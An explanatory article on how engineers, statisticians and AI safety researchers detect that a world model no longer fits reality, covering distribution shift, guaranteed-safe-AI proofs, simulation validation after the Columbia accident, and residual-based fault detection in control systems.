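# Detecting when the world has left a world model's domain of validity

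## What does it mean for a world model to have a domain of validity?

A world model is any model, hand-written or learned from data, that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. Engineers write them for aircraft controllers, epidemiologists write them for the spread of disease, and robots increasingly learn their own. No such model is accurate everywhere. A model's domain of validity is the set of conditions under which its predictions are accurate enough for a stated purpose. A system that plans with the model can safely rely on it only while those conditions last, and there is often no obvious sign when they end. Engineers, statisticians and AI researchers have each developed ways to detect this, mostly in separate literatures.

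In AI, "world model" often has a narrower sense. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes a world model as an internal representation that a system uses to interpret its environment and anticipate how it may evolve. But the problem of detecting when the world has left a model's domain of validity also arises outside AI, for example when a driver relies on a rule of thumb.

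### A rule for braking

An average family car's braking distance on a dry road, in metres, is roughly the square of its speed in kilometres per hour divided by 180. That gives 20 metres at 60 km/h and about 56 at 100 km/h. The rule matches, to the nearest metre, every dry-road braking distance from 40 to 110 km/h in the Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads*. It is a very small world model because it predicts how far the car will travel after the driver brakes.

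Now let it rain. At 100 km/h the Queensland table gives a braking distance of 80 metres on a wet road. The difference between what a model predicted and what actually happened is the residual, here 24 metres, or about five car lengths. The arithmetic is as good as it was before. But the 180 stands for a deceleration of roughly 7 metres per second squared, and tyres on a wet road manage something nearer 5. (Divide by 125 instead, and the rule fits the wet column to within a metre.)

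Whether 24 metres matters depends on what the rule is for. It matters a great deal for choosing a gap to the car in front, but hardly at all for estimating when one will get home. Biglari and Denil (2025), in *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, define validity by the decisions a model leads to. They compared a crude model of highway traffic, in which each car keeps a constant acceleration, with a detailed simulation. They counted the crude model as valid wherever both led to the same decision about changing lanes, even if the predicted trajectories differed. The detailed simulation is also a model, and they trust it only within its validation domain, meaning the conditions under which someone has compared it with reality. The conditions under which people use a model are its application domain, which may differ from its validation domain.

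A monitor is a procedure that runs during operation and raises an alarm when the model seems not to fit. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* includes one for British drivers in snow or ice, who are told to pick a safe place and brake gently to check their grip. Suppose a car did this automatically, comparing every stop with the dry-road rule and raising an alarm whenever the residual passed some threshold. With the threshold at 2 metres, braking slightly too gently on a dry road would set off a false alarm, meaning an alarm when nothing has changed. With the threshold at 20 metres, false alarms would be rare, but the car would miss rain in town, because at 40 km/h a wet road lengthens a stop by only 4 metres.

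The detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, from a change to the alarm. It has a minimum that no choice of threshold can lower. For example, a car that cruises through rain for an hour without braking produces no residuals during that hour, so its delay is at least an hour.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms exactly. A monitor outputs 0 or 1 after each observation, and the first 1 is the alarm. The monitor is valid at level α if, in any environment that matches the model, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most α. Of two monitors valid at the same level, the better one raises the alarm sooner when the environment does not match the model.

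### Why most regularities come with conditions

Nancy Cartwright (1999), in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, argues that rules that hold in all conditions, rain included, are much scarcer than people suppose. On her account, it takes a nomological machine to produce a regularity. A nomological machine is an arrangement of parts, fixed enough and with stable enough capacities, that behaves regularly when it operates repeatedly in a stable enough environment. The law describes the machine's output. A sound car on dry asphalt is one of these machines, and the braking rule is its law.

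Cartwright's own example is a planet and the Sun, whose gravitational attraction produces an elliptical orbit only if no other massive body pulls on them. She calls the absence of such outside influences, on which the regularity depends, a shielding condition. She extends the point to Newton's second law, since a body won't accelerate at F/m "if the wind is blowing too hard". Including the wind in F as one more force, as a physicist would, may well be right as physics, but it is little help to someone who has to predict the motion and has not measured the wind.

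Philosophers call a law that holds only under such conditions a ceteris paribus law, from the Latin for "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) separates two readings. The comparative reading requires only that other factors stay the same. The exclusive reading requires that disturbing factors be absent, and Cartwright has suggested "other things being right" as a better translation for it. Steady rain is a disturbing factor, but it stays the same as speed changes. In the wet column of the Queensland table, doubling the speed from 50 to 100 km/h still quadruples the braking distance, from 20 metres to 80, so the comparative law holds even though the prediction of 56 metres is wrong.

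Listing the conditions, such as a dry road, sound brakes, level ground and no trailer, works for some laws, but for many others the list has no end. The encyclopedia's example is the law that birds can fly, which still has exceptions after any finite set of them is ruled out. This creates a dilemma, which the encyclopedia traces to the philosophers Lange and Hempel. The law is false without an escape clause, but adding "unless something interferes" risks leaving it with no content, because every failure then counts as interference. Some philosophers conclude that there are no genuine ceteris paribus laws.

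Any finite list of the conditions a world model depends on will miss some, while defining its domain of validity as "wherever the model works" covers them all but is useless as a warning. It is therefore sensible to check the listed conditions directly and also to monitor the residuals, the differences between the model's predictions and what is observed, for signs of conditions that nobody thought to list.

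Another option is to build a bigger model. Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, note that an astronomer can either rule out other planets or add them to the machine. Adding them makes the predictions more accurate but the model more complicated, and the more specific the arrangement, the fewer cases it fits.

### Four ways of leaving the domain

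The Queensland table stops at 110 km/h. At 180 km/h the braking rule gives 180 metres, but the table has no figure to check this against. The input is outside the tested range, and the physics may or may not be the same there. A related case in statistics is covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it as a change in p(x), the probabilities of the inputs, while p(y|x), the probabilities of the outcomes given an input, stays constant. Its example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Covariate shift can raise a model's average error even when none of the inputs are new, because the model may meet its hard cases more often than it used to.

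As a car's brake pads wear down, the car takes longer to stop, even if the driver travels at the same speeds and presses the pedal in the same way. This is an example of concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same, so checking the inputs can't reveal it.

The world can also leave a model's domain of validity when a variable the model omits starts to matter. The braking rule doesn't include water on the road, which causes no error as long as every road is dry. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better calibration of a model's probabilities cannot repair this sort of gap, because a hazard outside the possibilities the model represents never receives a probability. The distinction between an omitted variable and a changed link is partly a matter of description, since pad thickness could also be called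 an omitted variable. Whether rain counts as a concept shift or a covariate shift likewise depends on the model. Rain is a concept shift if the model has no input for water, but it becomes a covariate shift once the model has a wetness sensor and has learned how wet roads affect braking.

The last way the world can leave a model's domain of validity is through a self-caused shift, a change in the data that the system's own predictions or actions bring about. Ma and colleagues describe a car waiting to turn left across traffic. Whether it waits, creeps forward or accelerates affects what other road users do, so the future it is trying to predict depends partly on its own choice. Pemberton and Cartwright argue similarly that a social policy intervention typically acts by changing the machine that produced the old regularity.

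A monitor can't observe any of this directly. It receives only inputs and residuals, and different problems can produce the same residual. An 80-metre stop from 100 km/h is consistent with rain, but also with worn brake pads. Similarly, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newtonian principles predicted, and the residual led astronomers to Neptune. Cartwright reads this as a failure of shielding, because the description of the circumstances had left out a planet. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers looked for another hidden planet, but there wasn't one. The theory of gravity was at fault, and general relativity accounted for the discrepancy.

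Symptoms can even cancel out. Kurečka and colleagues describe an agent on a line of cells that tries to step left or right. According to the model, an attempted step succeeds with probability 0.75 in either direction, with a tolerance from 0.65 to 0.85. In the real environment, a wind blows to the right, so steps to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and steps to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the tolerance. Yet an agent that goes left and right equally often will succeed 75% of the time overall, as the model predicts. A monitor that only counts total successes will therefore miss the problem, while one that keeps a separate count for each direction will detect it. Kurečka and colleagues show that some existing monitors, which reduce each step to a single score, can miss systematic errors in this way.

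### What this means for proofs of safety

A good test record may not be enough for a machine that could do serious harm, so some engineers want a mathematical proof that the machine will behave. Such a proof is about a model, and if the model is wrong, the machine may still do what the proof ruled out, even if the proof has no errors.

Builders of autonomous vehicles write down an operational design domain, the conditions for which they design the system and argue that it is safe. Hodge and colleagues warn against assuming that the safety guarantees hold outside this domain. Staying inside it doesn't guarantee safety either. In their example of a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the car's software may never have learned that sign properly.

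In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a three-part plan for guaranteeing that AI systems are safe. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, ideally as a proof that others can check. They argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance, because a test result carries over only to conditions like those of the test. For instance, a self-driving car's first million safe miles may stop being informative if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

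Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same worry about the world model. The designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time, so the model has to represent its own domain of applicability, and the relevant aspects of that domain should be "auditable or monitorable at run time". They also suggest putting the domain into the specification. A proof that rests on physical theory should include the requirement that the system never leaves the conditions in which the theory is known to be accurate.

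Run-time monitoring is still part of the plan two years later. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lists it among the tools to develop and describes it as a check that observations agree with the mathematical model of the environment. But it is one of many items in the programme, whose initial focus is now cybersecurity.

Critics may doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, which an explicit model at least makes visible. That seems right. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a plan needs an accurate model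 only of the things it involves, while a safety proof needs one that covers everything relevant to harm.

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on how much a small chance of model error weakens a guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that, according to the model, the system satisfies its specification over n steps. Suppose also that at each step, given that the model has been right so far, it is wrong with probability at most ε. Then the model is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof applies whenever the model is right throughout, so the specification holds in the real world with at least that probability.

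If ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the model is right 99.9% of the time, but the guarantee for the whole run is only 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. An agent that makes ten decisions a second completes such a run in 100 seconds. To keep the guarantee at 99% over the same run, ε would have to be about one in 100,000.

The 37% is a lower bound rather than a forecast. A wrong model does not always lead to harm. For example, a braking rule that overestimates stopping distance leaves extra room to stop. Errors also tend to cluster. If one trip in a thousand is wet from start to finish and the rest are dry throughout, the braking rule has an error rate of 0.001 at every step, yet 99.9% of trips have no errors.

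The weak point is that the proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it, usually from a record of past predictions. A record from dry roads is poor evidence about ε in the rain. The value of ε may also depend on what the agent does.

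## How do engineers check that a simulation is being used where it was validated?

Engineers' main safeguard is to record the conditions in which they have compared a simulation with reality, and to check each new use against that record. The record is often limited, because engineers usually simulate a rocket or a reactor when testing the real thing in every condition would be too expensive or dangerous.

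Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks how accurately the computer solves the model's equations, given rounding, programming mistakes and the division of space and time into finite steps. Validation compares the model's results with experimental measurements. A program that implements the braking rule correctly, by squaring the speed and dividing by 180, passes verification even though the rule gives the wrong answer on a wet road. Only validation on a wet road could reveal that error.

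Each experiment is a point in a space with one axis for each model input. The validation domain consists of those points. The application domain is often larger, so engineers must either run more experiments or extrapolate.

A model's accuracy can vary between the conditions at which it was validated. In *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), a conversation between two members of the engineering-simulation association NAFEMS, Gregory Westwater asks William Oberkampf whether validating a model at room temperature and at 400 and 800 degrees Fahrenheit covers the temperatures in between. Oberkampf replies that engineers have assessed the model's accuracy at only those three points. The simulation will compute a result for any temperature in the range, but its approximations (that a beam bends only slightly, for instance) hold better in some parts of the range than in others.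 He thinks it is a poor assumption that the error stays constant between the tested points.

### Measuring the error and extrapolating it

A validation metric measures the disagreement between a model and an experiment. Roy and Oberkampf use the area between two curves. One curve shows the fraction of measurements from repeated experiments that fall at or below each value. The other shows the same fraction for predictions from repeated simulations with slightly varied inputs. The area has the same units as the measured quantity and is zero only if the two curves match.

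Their worked example, which uses invented measurements, is a wind tunnel for air at eight times the speed of sound. Air in the test section may condense below 80 kelvin (K) and damage whatever is in the tunnel. A single simulation run predicts 85.3 K, which seems safe. The tunnel will run at a pressure of 20 megapascals (MPa), but the validation experiments are at 7, 10 and 12 MPa. At 10 MPa, the ten measurements average 82.4 K, about 3 K colder than the model predicts, and the area is 2.89 K. The area is 3.1 K at 7 MPa and 2.8 K at 12 MPa.

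To estimate the error at 20 MPa, Roy and Oberkampf fit a straight line to the three areas:

d = 3.518 − 0.0608p,

where p is the pressure in megapascals and d the area in kelvin. At 20 MPa this gives 2.30 K. They then add 0.97 K, half the width of a 95% prediction interval, because a line through three points is uncertain and becomes more so further from the data. The resulting 3.27 K widens the predicted range of temperatures on both sides. So does another 0.86 K for numerical error, which comes from verification. With the uncertain inputs included as well, the chance of dropping below 80 K could be as high as 25%.

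This is clearly better than ignoring the model's error or tuning the model until it fits the tests, the two practices Roy and Oberkampf want to replace. But the line slopes downwards, so the best estimate is that the model is more accurate at 20 MPa than at any pressure in the experiments, and only the added margin offsets this.

Another reason for caution is that air flows smoothly along the tunnel wall at the test pressures but may be turbulent at 20 MPa. Roy and Oberkampf know about turbulence, so they can allow for it by treating the effective width of the tunnel as uncertain. But three tests in smooth flow could not reveal a change that nobody has thought of. Roy and Oberkampf accept that some errors of this sort are hard to identify, especially in a very large extrapolation. They write that beyond the validation domain, one has to give up assessing accuracy and settle for estimating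 uncertainty.

### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues recount the events in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, drawing on the accident board's report.

Crater dates from the Apollo programme, which used it to predict the pits that tiny meteoroids make. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers adapted it to the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Within its validated limits, Crater predicted more damage than occurred. The foam that struck Columbia had an estimated size 400 times larger than those limits covered. The engineer who ran the program was formally trained and certified but had used it only twice before.

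Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the thickness of the tile. The engineers discounted this because tests with small projectiles had shown that Crater overestimated depth, and because the program left out the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had not reached the shuttle's skin. On 1 February Columbia broke up during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

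The first reason has the same flaw as the prediction it was meant to correct, because it also extrapolates from small projectiles to a large one. The engineers knew that Crater overestimated the damage from small projectiles, and they assumed that it would do the same for the foam. The second reason is better physics, but it shows only that a dense layer helps, not how much it helps against an object of that size.

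The loss of Columbia doesn't show that Crater was right, because the fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon rather than tile. The accident board found that conclusions about damage to that material also rested mainly on judgement. The failure lay in how people handled the discrepancy between the size of the foam and Crater's test database, which takes only a few seconds to detect. According to the board, nobody ever presented the analysis's assumptions and uncertainties in full to the managers in charge of the mission.

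### What NASA now requires

NASA responded with a standard for simulations, first issued in permanent form in 2008. The current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), also known as NASA-STD-7009B, defines two boundaries. The domain of validation encloses the inputs for which the model's results compare favourably with reality or an accepted substitute. (This is stricter than Roy and Oberkampf's validation domain, which also includes tests where the results compared poorly.) The model's limits are wider, and the model does not function correctly beyond them. Engineers may extrapolate in the region between the two boundaries.

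Before anyone runs the model, the people responsible must compare the proposed use with the model's permissible uses. They must either stay within those uses and the domain of validation or attach a placard to the results stating which type of limit was exceeded, how far it was exceeded, and how this affects the results. A report to decision makers must also warn of any violated assumptions, estimate the uncertainty or state that no estimate is available, and describe the qualifications of the people who ran the model.

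Under these rules, Crater's output would have reached the mission managers with a note that the projectile was 400 times too large and that the analyst had used the program twice before. That might have prompted more questions, though the managers could still have accepted the engineers' judgement. The standard sets no minimum level of credibility. NASA highly recommends the standard for critical decisions, but it is binding only where a programme, project or contract requires it.

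In a handbook on applying the standard, NASA (2026) gives the example of treating air as a perfect gas. This assumption works for many flows below or slightly above the speed of sound, but it may fail for a spacecraft entering an atmosphere, where the gas becomes very hot. NASA also advises developers to build checks into the program that report, for example, when an input falls outside the range of a table.

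If a model makes a prediction outside its domain and operational data later confirm the prediction, NASA allows engineers to extend the domain. This is reasonable as long as they extend it only around the conditions actually encountered.

For AI models, even the first step may be impossible. Developers often publish a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, but not its training data. The handbook warns that outsiders may then be unable to evaluate the model, let alone record the conditions under which it has been tested.

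### Records that software can read

When a car chooses between models while driving, there is no time for a person to read a placard about where each model is valid, so the car's software needs that information in a form it can use. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (Biglari and Denil, 2023) uses a record called a validity frame. It contains the model's structure, the properties it predicts and the influencing factors, which are outside conditions that can affect whether the model's predictions are right. It also specifies the platform the model runs on, how well the model matches the real system and which tests can confirm or refute the match.

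Biglari and Denil tried this in a simulation of three cars on a highway. The rearmost and fastest car had to decide whether to change lanes, and it had three models for predicting where the other two would go. The first used their speed and acceleration. The second used only their speed, which took less computation. Both assumed that the other cars would stay in their lanes. The third simulated every car's lane-changing decisions, which took much more computation.

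The influencing factor was a turn signal. The designers arranged the models in a decision tree beforehand, so at run time the fast car only had to check the signal of the car ahead and follow the matching branch. If the car ahead was not signalling, the simple models were valid and the fast car changed lanes. Otherwise, it used the model that needed more computation and stayed where it was.

The experiment shows that a program can use a listed condition to choose a model, but Biglari and Denil report no measurements of how much computation this saves. Their pseudocode for choosing between the two simple models compares the results of both, which would take more computation than always running the better one. Any saving depends on working out in advance where the two models agree. Biglari and Denil also assume that all the models have already passed validation.

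A frame covers only the factors its designers included. Biglari and Denil mention traffic, road and weather conditions as possible additions. A driver who changes lanes without signalling would be harder to handle, because every listed condition would still be satisfied and the software would keep using the wrong model.

### Why range checks weaken as inputs multiply

The simplest automatic check gives each input a permitted range. Suppose a model has 20 independent inputs, and each range covers 95% of that input's ordinary values. The chance that an ordinary case passes all 20 checks is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two thirds of ordinary cases would set off an alarm. To let 95% of ordinary cases through, each range would have to cover 99.74% of ordinary values. For inputs that follow a bell curve, that means widening the range from about two standard deviations either side of the average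 to about three, which makes each check less sensitive.

Checking each input separately against its tested range doesn't show that anyone has tested the combination of inputs. Suppose engineers have tested a car's brakes at 110 km/h on a dry road and at 30 km/h on ice. A car doing 110 km/h on ice would pass both checks, because the speed and the surface are each within the tested range.

One remedy is to replace the ranges with the convex hull of the tests, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. With two inputs, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. The hull can be much smaller than the region the ranges allow. Suppose engineers vary one input at a time, testing its minimum and maximum while holding the others at their middle values. With two inputs, the hull of these tests fills half of the rectangle that the ranges allow. With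 three, it fills a sixth of the box. With 20, there are 40 tests, and the hull fills 1/20! of the box, less than a billionth of a billionth.

The hull makes a poor alarm when there are many inputs, because new data then almost always fall outside the hull of past data. If 20 independent inputs each follow a bell curve, a typical new case is √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations from the centre. It can be inside the hull only if at least one past case went at least as far in the same direction, and the chance of that is about four in a million for each past case. With 1,000 past cases, the typical new one has at most a 0.4% chance of being inside. With 100 inputs, the typical distance is 10 standard deviations, and no realistic amount of data would make the hull likely to contain a typical new case.

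Having many inputs doesn't mean that a model is always extrapolating or that nobody should trust it. Adding the car's colour to the braking model's inputs would put more cases outside the hull without making any prediction worse. Real inputs are also rarely independent. The readings from a hundred temperature sensors on one engine mostly rise and fall together, so the data may vary in only a few directions, and a hull drawn in those directions may well contain the new cases. And a model built on physical laws, as Oberkampf explains in the NAFEMS conversation, calculates each new case afresh instead of averaging nearby cases, so its accuracy depends on whether its assumptions hold there.

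A simulation can also be inaccurate inside the hull. Engineers might test a structure only at frequencies well below and well above its resonant frequency. The hull would then include the resonant frequency, where the structure shakes most, even though they had not tested it there.

It is more useful to ask how close a new case is to one that somebody has tested, but Oberkampf points out that closeness is hard to define in a space with many dimensions. There is no natural way to compare a difference of 10 km/h in speed with a difference of a millimetre in water depth. A sensible measure would weight each input by how quickly the model's error grows as that input changes, but engineers usually don't know this. Range checks are still worth doing because they take little effort and would have caught the misuse of Crater, but they aren't enough on their own when there are many inputs.

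### Validating again while the system runs

Besides checking whether conditions look familiar, engineers can keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens. This is easiest with a digital twin, a model of one physical system that engineers keep updating with live data from that system. A twin can become inaccurate as the system's parts wear or people replace them.

In *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, Mertens and Denil (2025) treated every trip of a laboratory gantry crane as a validation experiment. The crane was about 70 cm across, a miniature of those that load container ships. Software simulated each trip, then used the measurements from the real trip to compute several validation metrics for the cart's position, the cart's speed and the angle of the swinging container. The alarm threshold for each metric was its highest value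 in ten normal trips.

Mertens and Denil wanted to imitate worn bearings, which would keep the cart from reaching its usual top speed. Tightening the cart's screws had this effect, but it was hard to return them to exactly their original setting. So they left the crane unchanged and instead raised the top speed in the model by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, with ten trips at each setting.

The average relative error in position detected a mismatch of just 2%. The root mean square error, a standard measure of the typical gap between two curves, detected a mismatch from 5% in speed, 10% in position and 15% in angle. Other metrics failed, including one that scales each residual by the spread of the simulated values, which stayed around or below its threshold even for large mismatches. This was surprising because all the metrics had responded properly in an earlier, purely simulated study of a rope with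 the wrong length. Mertens and Denil suspect that their method is partly to blame. The crane plans its movements with the same model, so changing the model also changed the cart's planned route, and the old thresholds may not have suited the new routes.

The thresholds also allow more false alarms than they may appear to. If an eleventh normal trip is statistically like the first ten, it has a one in eleven chance of scoring higher than all of them, so each metric would raise a false alarm on about 9% of normal trips on average. That is a lot for a crane that works all day. Control engineers can set such thresholds more carefully with statistical tests on residuals.

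After an alarm, the software tried to repair the twin by searching for the top speed that best fitted the recorded movements. The true value was 0.282 metres per second. When the search started from the model's original figure, which was too high, it gave 0.294 on average, with a wide scatter. Mertens and Denil had seen that the cart was slower than predicted, so they also tried starting the search 10% lower, which gave 0.279 with much less scatter. A repair like this works only if the equations are still right and a number in them has changed. It would not help if the crane had moved outdoors, because the model has no term for wind pushing the container. The metrics might well raise an alarm, but they couldn't show that wind was the cause.

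Continuous validation is also limited to the conditions the system meets in ordinary work. Engineers can't send a port's crane on risky trips to find out where its model fails, so the first evidence of a bad prediction may come while the crane is relying on it.

Much research on digital twins still needs to move from single components to whole systems. In *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers usually develop and test the parts of a twin separately. For example, they tend to judge a fast approximate model by its accuracy on stored data, although its errors can spread through the other parts and the quality of the final decision is what matters. Earlier reviews also paid little attention to how engineers should validate and maintain learned models that interact continuously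 with a physical system. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of digital-twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the twin to the physical system.

Chen and colleagues' list of problems for future research includes validating a simulation with little incoming data, and monitoring for drift and departures from the operational domain when sensors observe only part of the system. The second problem did not arise with the laboratory crane, because its sensors supplied every starting value the simulation needed. In more complex systems, engineers have to estimate some of those values, often with help from the model they are trying to check.

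## How does a control system tell from prediction errors that its model no longer fits?

A control system measures what a machine (the "plant") is doing and adjusts the machine's inputs, as a thermostat does with a boiler. If the control system includes a model of the plant, it can predict each sensor reading before it arrives. The difference between the actual reading and the prediction is called the residual. A residual too large for ordinary noise to explain is a sign that the model no longer fits.

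### From a sensor reading to a scaled residual

The standard model is linear and moves in steps:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as positions, speeds or temperatures that describes the plant's condition at step k. The inputs are u and the sensor readings are y. A and B describe how the state changes, and C describes what the sensors measure. The terms w and v are random disturbances and sensor noise, respectively.

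One could start a copy of the model and feed it the same inputs as the plant, but a wrong starting state or a run of disturbances might push the two apart. An observer is a copy that corrects itself after every reading:

x̂ₖ₊₁ = Ax̂ₖ + Buₖ + L(yₖ − Cx̂ₖ)

The hat marks an estimate. The bracket is the residual, and L determines how far each residual moves the estimate. Esna Ashari and Feron (2018) explain in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* that a suitable L makes the residual shrink to zero from any starting guess, if the plant matches the model and there is no noise. A fault then pushes the residual away from zero.

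Because of noise, the residual is never exactly zero, so engineers need to know how large it should normally be. A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates this from the variances of the disturbances and the sensor noise, and uses the result to set how strongly it corrects its estimate.

Take a water tank with a pump that can add or remove water. The state is the level in millimetres, and the model predicts that each minute the level changes by whatever the pump adds. Suppose the disturbances have variance Q = 1 and the sensor noise has variance R = 2. If P is the variance of the error in the predicted level, the filter calculates

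S = P + R, K = P/S, next P = (1 − K)P + Q.

S is the variance of the residual, and K is the fraction of each residual that the filter adds to its estimate. P settles at 2, S at 4 and K at ½. The residual therefore has a standard deviation of 2 mm while the model fits. If the filter predicts 500 mm and the sensor reads 504 mm, the residual is 4 mm and the new estimate is 502 mm.

The test divides the squared residual by its variance. For a residual of 4 mm and a variance of 4 mm², the result is 4²/4 = 4. If the model fits and the noise is normally distributed, this value has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. It exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. With 6.63 as the threshold, a residual of 4 mm does not raise an alarm, but one of more than 5.15 mm in either direction does.

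With several sensors, the scaled value is rᵀS⁻¹r, where r lists the residuals and S also includes how they vary together. The number of degrees of freedom equals the number of sensors, and the 1% threshold rises to 9.21 for two sensors and 11.34 for three. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, average the scaled values over a window and reject a model if the average is too large or too small. Residuals consistently smaller than expected also show that something in the model is wrong, though it may only be the estimate of the noise.

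### How long a small fault takes to show

Suppose the tank starts to leak 1 mm a minute. The leak adds 1 mm to the filter's error every minute, and the correction removes half of the error. The two balance when the error reaches 2 mm, so the residual settles at an average of −2 mm, or one standard deviation.

The test now triggers on about 6% of readings, so once the residual has settled, an alarm takes about 17 readings on average. By then the tank has lost 17 mm. When nothing is wrong, the test gives a false alarm every 100 readings on average. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence of this leak, because it is only about six times as likely with the leak as without it.

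Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), a survey, gives a false-alarm rate of 4.6% for a threshold of two standard deviations and 0.3% for three. It calls the remaining 95.4% and 99.7% detection probabilities, which is misleading, since they are the chances that a healthy plant stays below the threshold. The chance of detecting a fault depends on the fault's size. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the leak would trigger the test on only 2.3% of readings, so detection would take 44 readings on average.

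Another option is to ignore isolated alarms. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that labels a robot as suspect only after several triggers in a row, and as faulty only after more. If the tank's monitor required three alarms in a row at the 1% threshold, it would raise about one false alarm per million readings, or one every two years. But it would take about 5,500 readings on average, or nearly four days, to detect the leak. The rule works well for large faults that last, but small ones are better detected by adding up the evidence from many readings, as change-point detection methods do.

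Engineers also use the test to protect the filter from bad readings. In *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025), a filter that ignored readings with large scaled residuals stayed accurate through a brief spike in a sensor's output. It did poorly when a sensor dropped out intermittently, but monitoring a sequence of residuals helped. Ignoring a reading makes sense if the sensor is faulty, but if the model is wrong, the filter discards readings that could correct its estimate.

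### Allowing for a model that was never exact

The 1% false-alarm rate holds only if the model is right in every respect, including the noise. If the tank's residual had a standard deviation of 2.5 mm instead of 2, the rate would be 3.9%. Errors in A and B also produce residuals, which tend to be larger when the inputs and outputs are larger. Engineers therefore widen the threshold to cover the errors they expect, which makes the monitor less sensitive to faults.

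Ding, Li and Liu (2022), in *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems*, measured this effect on a laboratory rig with three connected water tanks. They allowed for errors of up to ±3.3% in the tank and pipe sizes and the flow coefficients, and calculated that these errors could produce a residual of up to 5.2% of the combined size of the inputs and outputs. They then compared three detectors on a 5% leak in one tank and, separately, a 7% blockage in a pipe. Each detector used the residuals from a ten-minute window.

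The detector that used a Kalman filter missed both faults, the leak and the blockage. Another used an observer designed so that every pattern of deviation affected the residual equally, and it caught only the leak. The last detector caught both. It used the same observer with a tighter threshold, which Ding and colleagues calculated from the measured inputs and outputs instead of from a worst-case bound on the outputs.

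The Kalman filter did badly because its design accounts for noise but not for model errors. Compared with the other observer, it magnified some patterns of deviation by a factor of up to 1.63 and shrank others to 0.056 of their size. The threshold had to be high enough to allow for the magnified patterns, so a fault that produced a shrunken pattern could go unnoticed.

A fault detector that allows for model error will miss some real faults, though better design can reduce how many. For example, if the threshold is set high enough that any pipe within 3.3% of its nominal size raises no alarm, a blockage that narrows the pipe by 3% won't raise one either.

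If the noise level varies, a single threshold on prediction error will be too tight in noisy conditions or too loose in quiet ones. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on fault-free data to predict both a sensor reading and the uncertainty of that prediction, then scaled the alarm threshold to that uncertainty. On recordings from a car engine on a test bench, switching from fixed to adaptive thresholds reduced false alarms from 2.5% to 0.5% of fault-free samples, while the share of faulty samples missed rose from 34.6% to 35.9%.

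That is a good bargain, but the same change cost more on a truck's exhaust-cleaning system. False alarms fell from 15.0% to 3.8% of samples, while missed detections rose from 36.5% to 47.9%. (A fault missed in one sample may still show up in the next, so these are not the shares of faults that went undetected altogether.)

### Locating the fault

An alarm shows that the plant and the model disagree, but not where. To locate a fault, engineers compute several residuals that use different parts of the model and check which ones trigger alarms.

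Ng, Frisk and Krysander (2020), in *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation*, explain the idea with a small system in which an input drives one quantity, which in turn drives another. One can picture a heater that warms a metal plate, which warms a room, with a thermometer on the plate and another in the room. The heater command and the model are enough to predict both thermometers. The plate's thermometer can also serve to predict the room's, without using the heater command at all. Each fault then triggers a different pair of residuals:

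| Fault | Plate, predicted from heater command | Room, predicted from heater command | Room, predicted from plate thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| Plate thermometer | alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| Room thermometer | no alarm | alarm | alarm |

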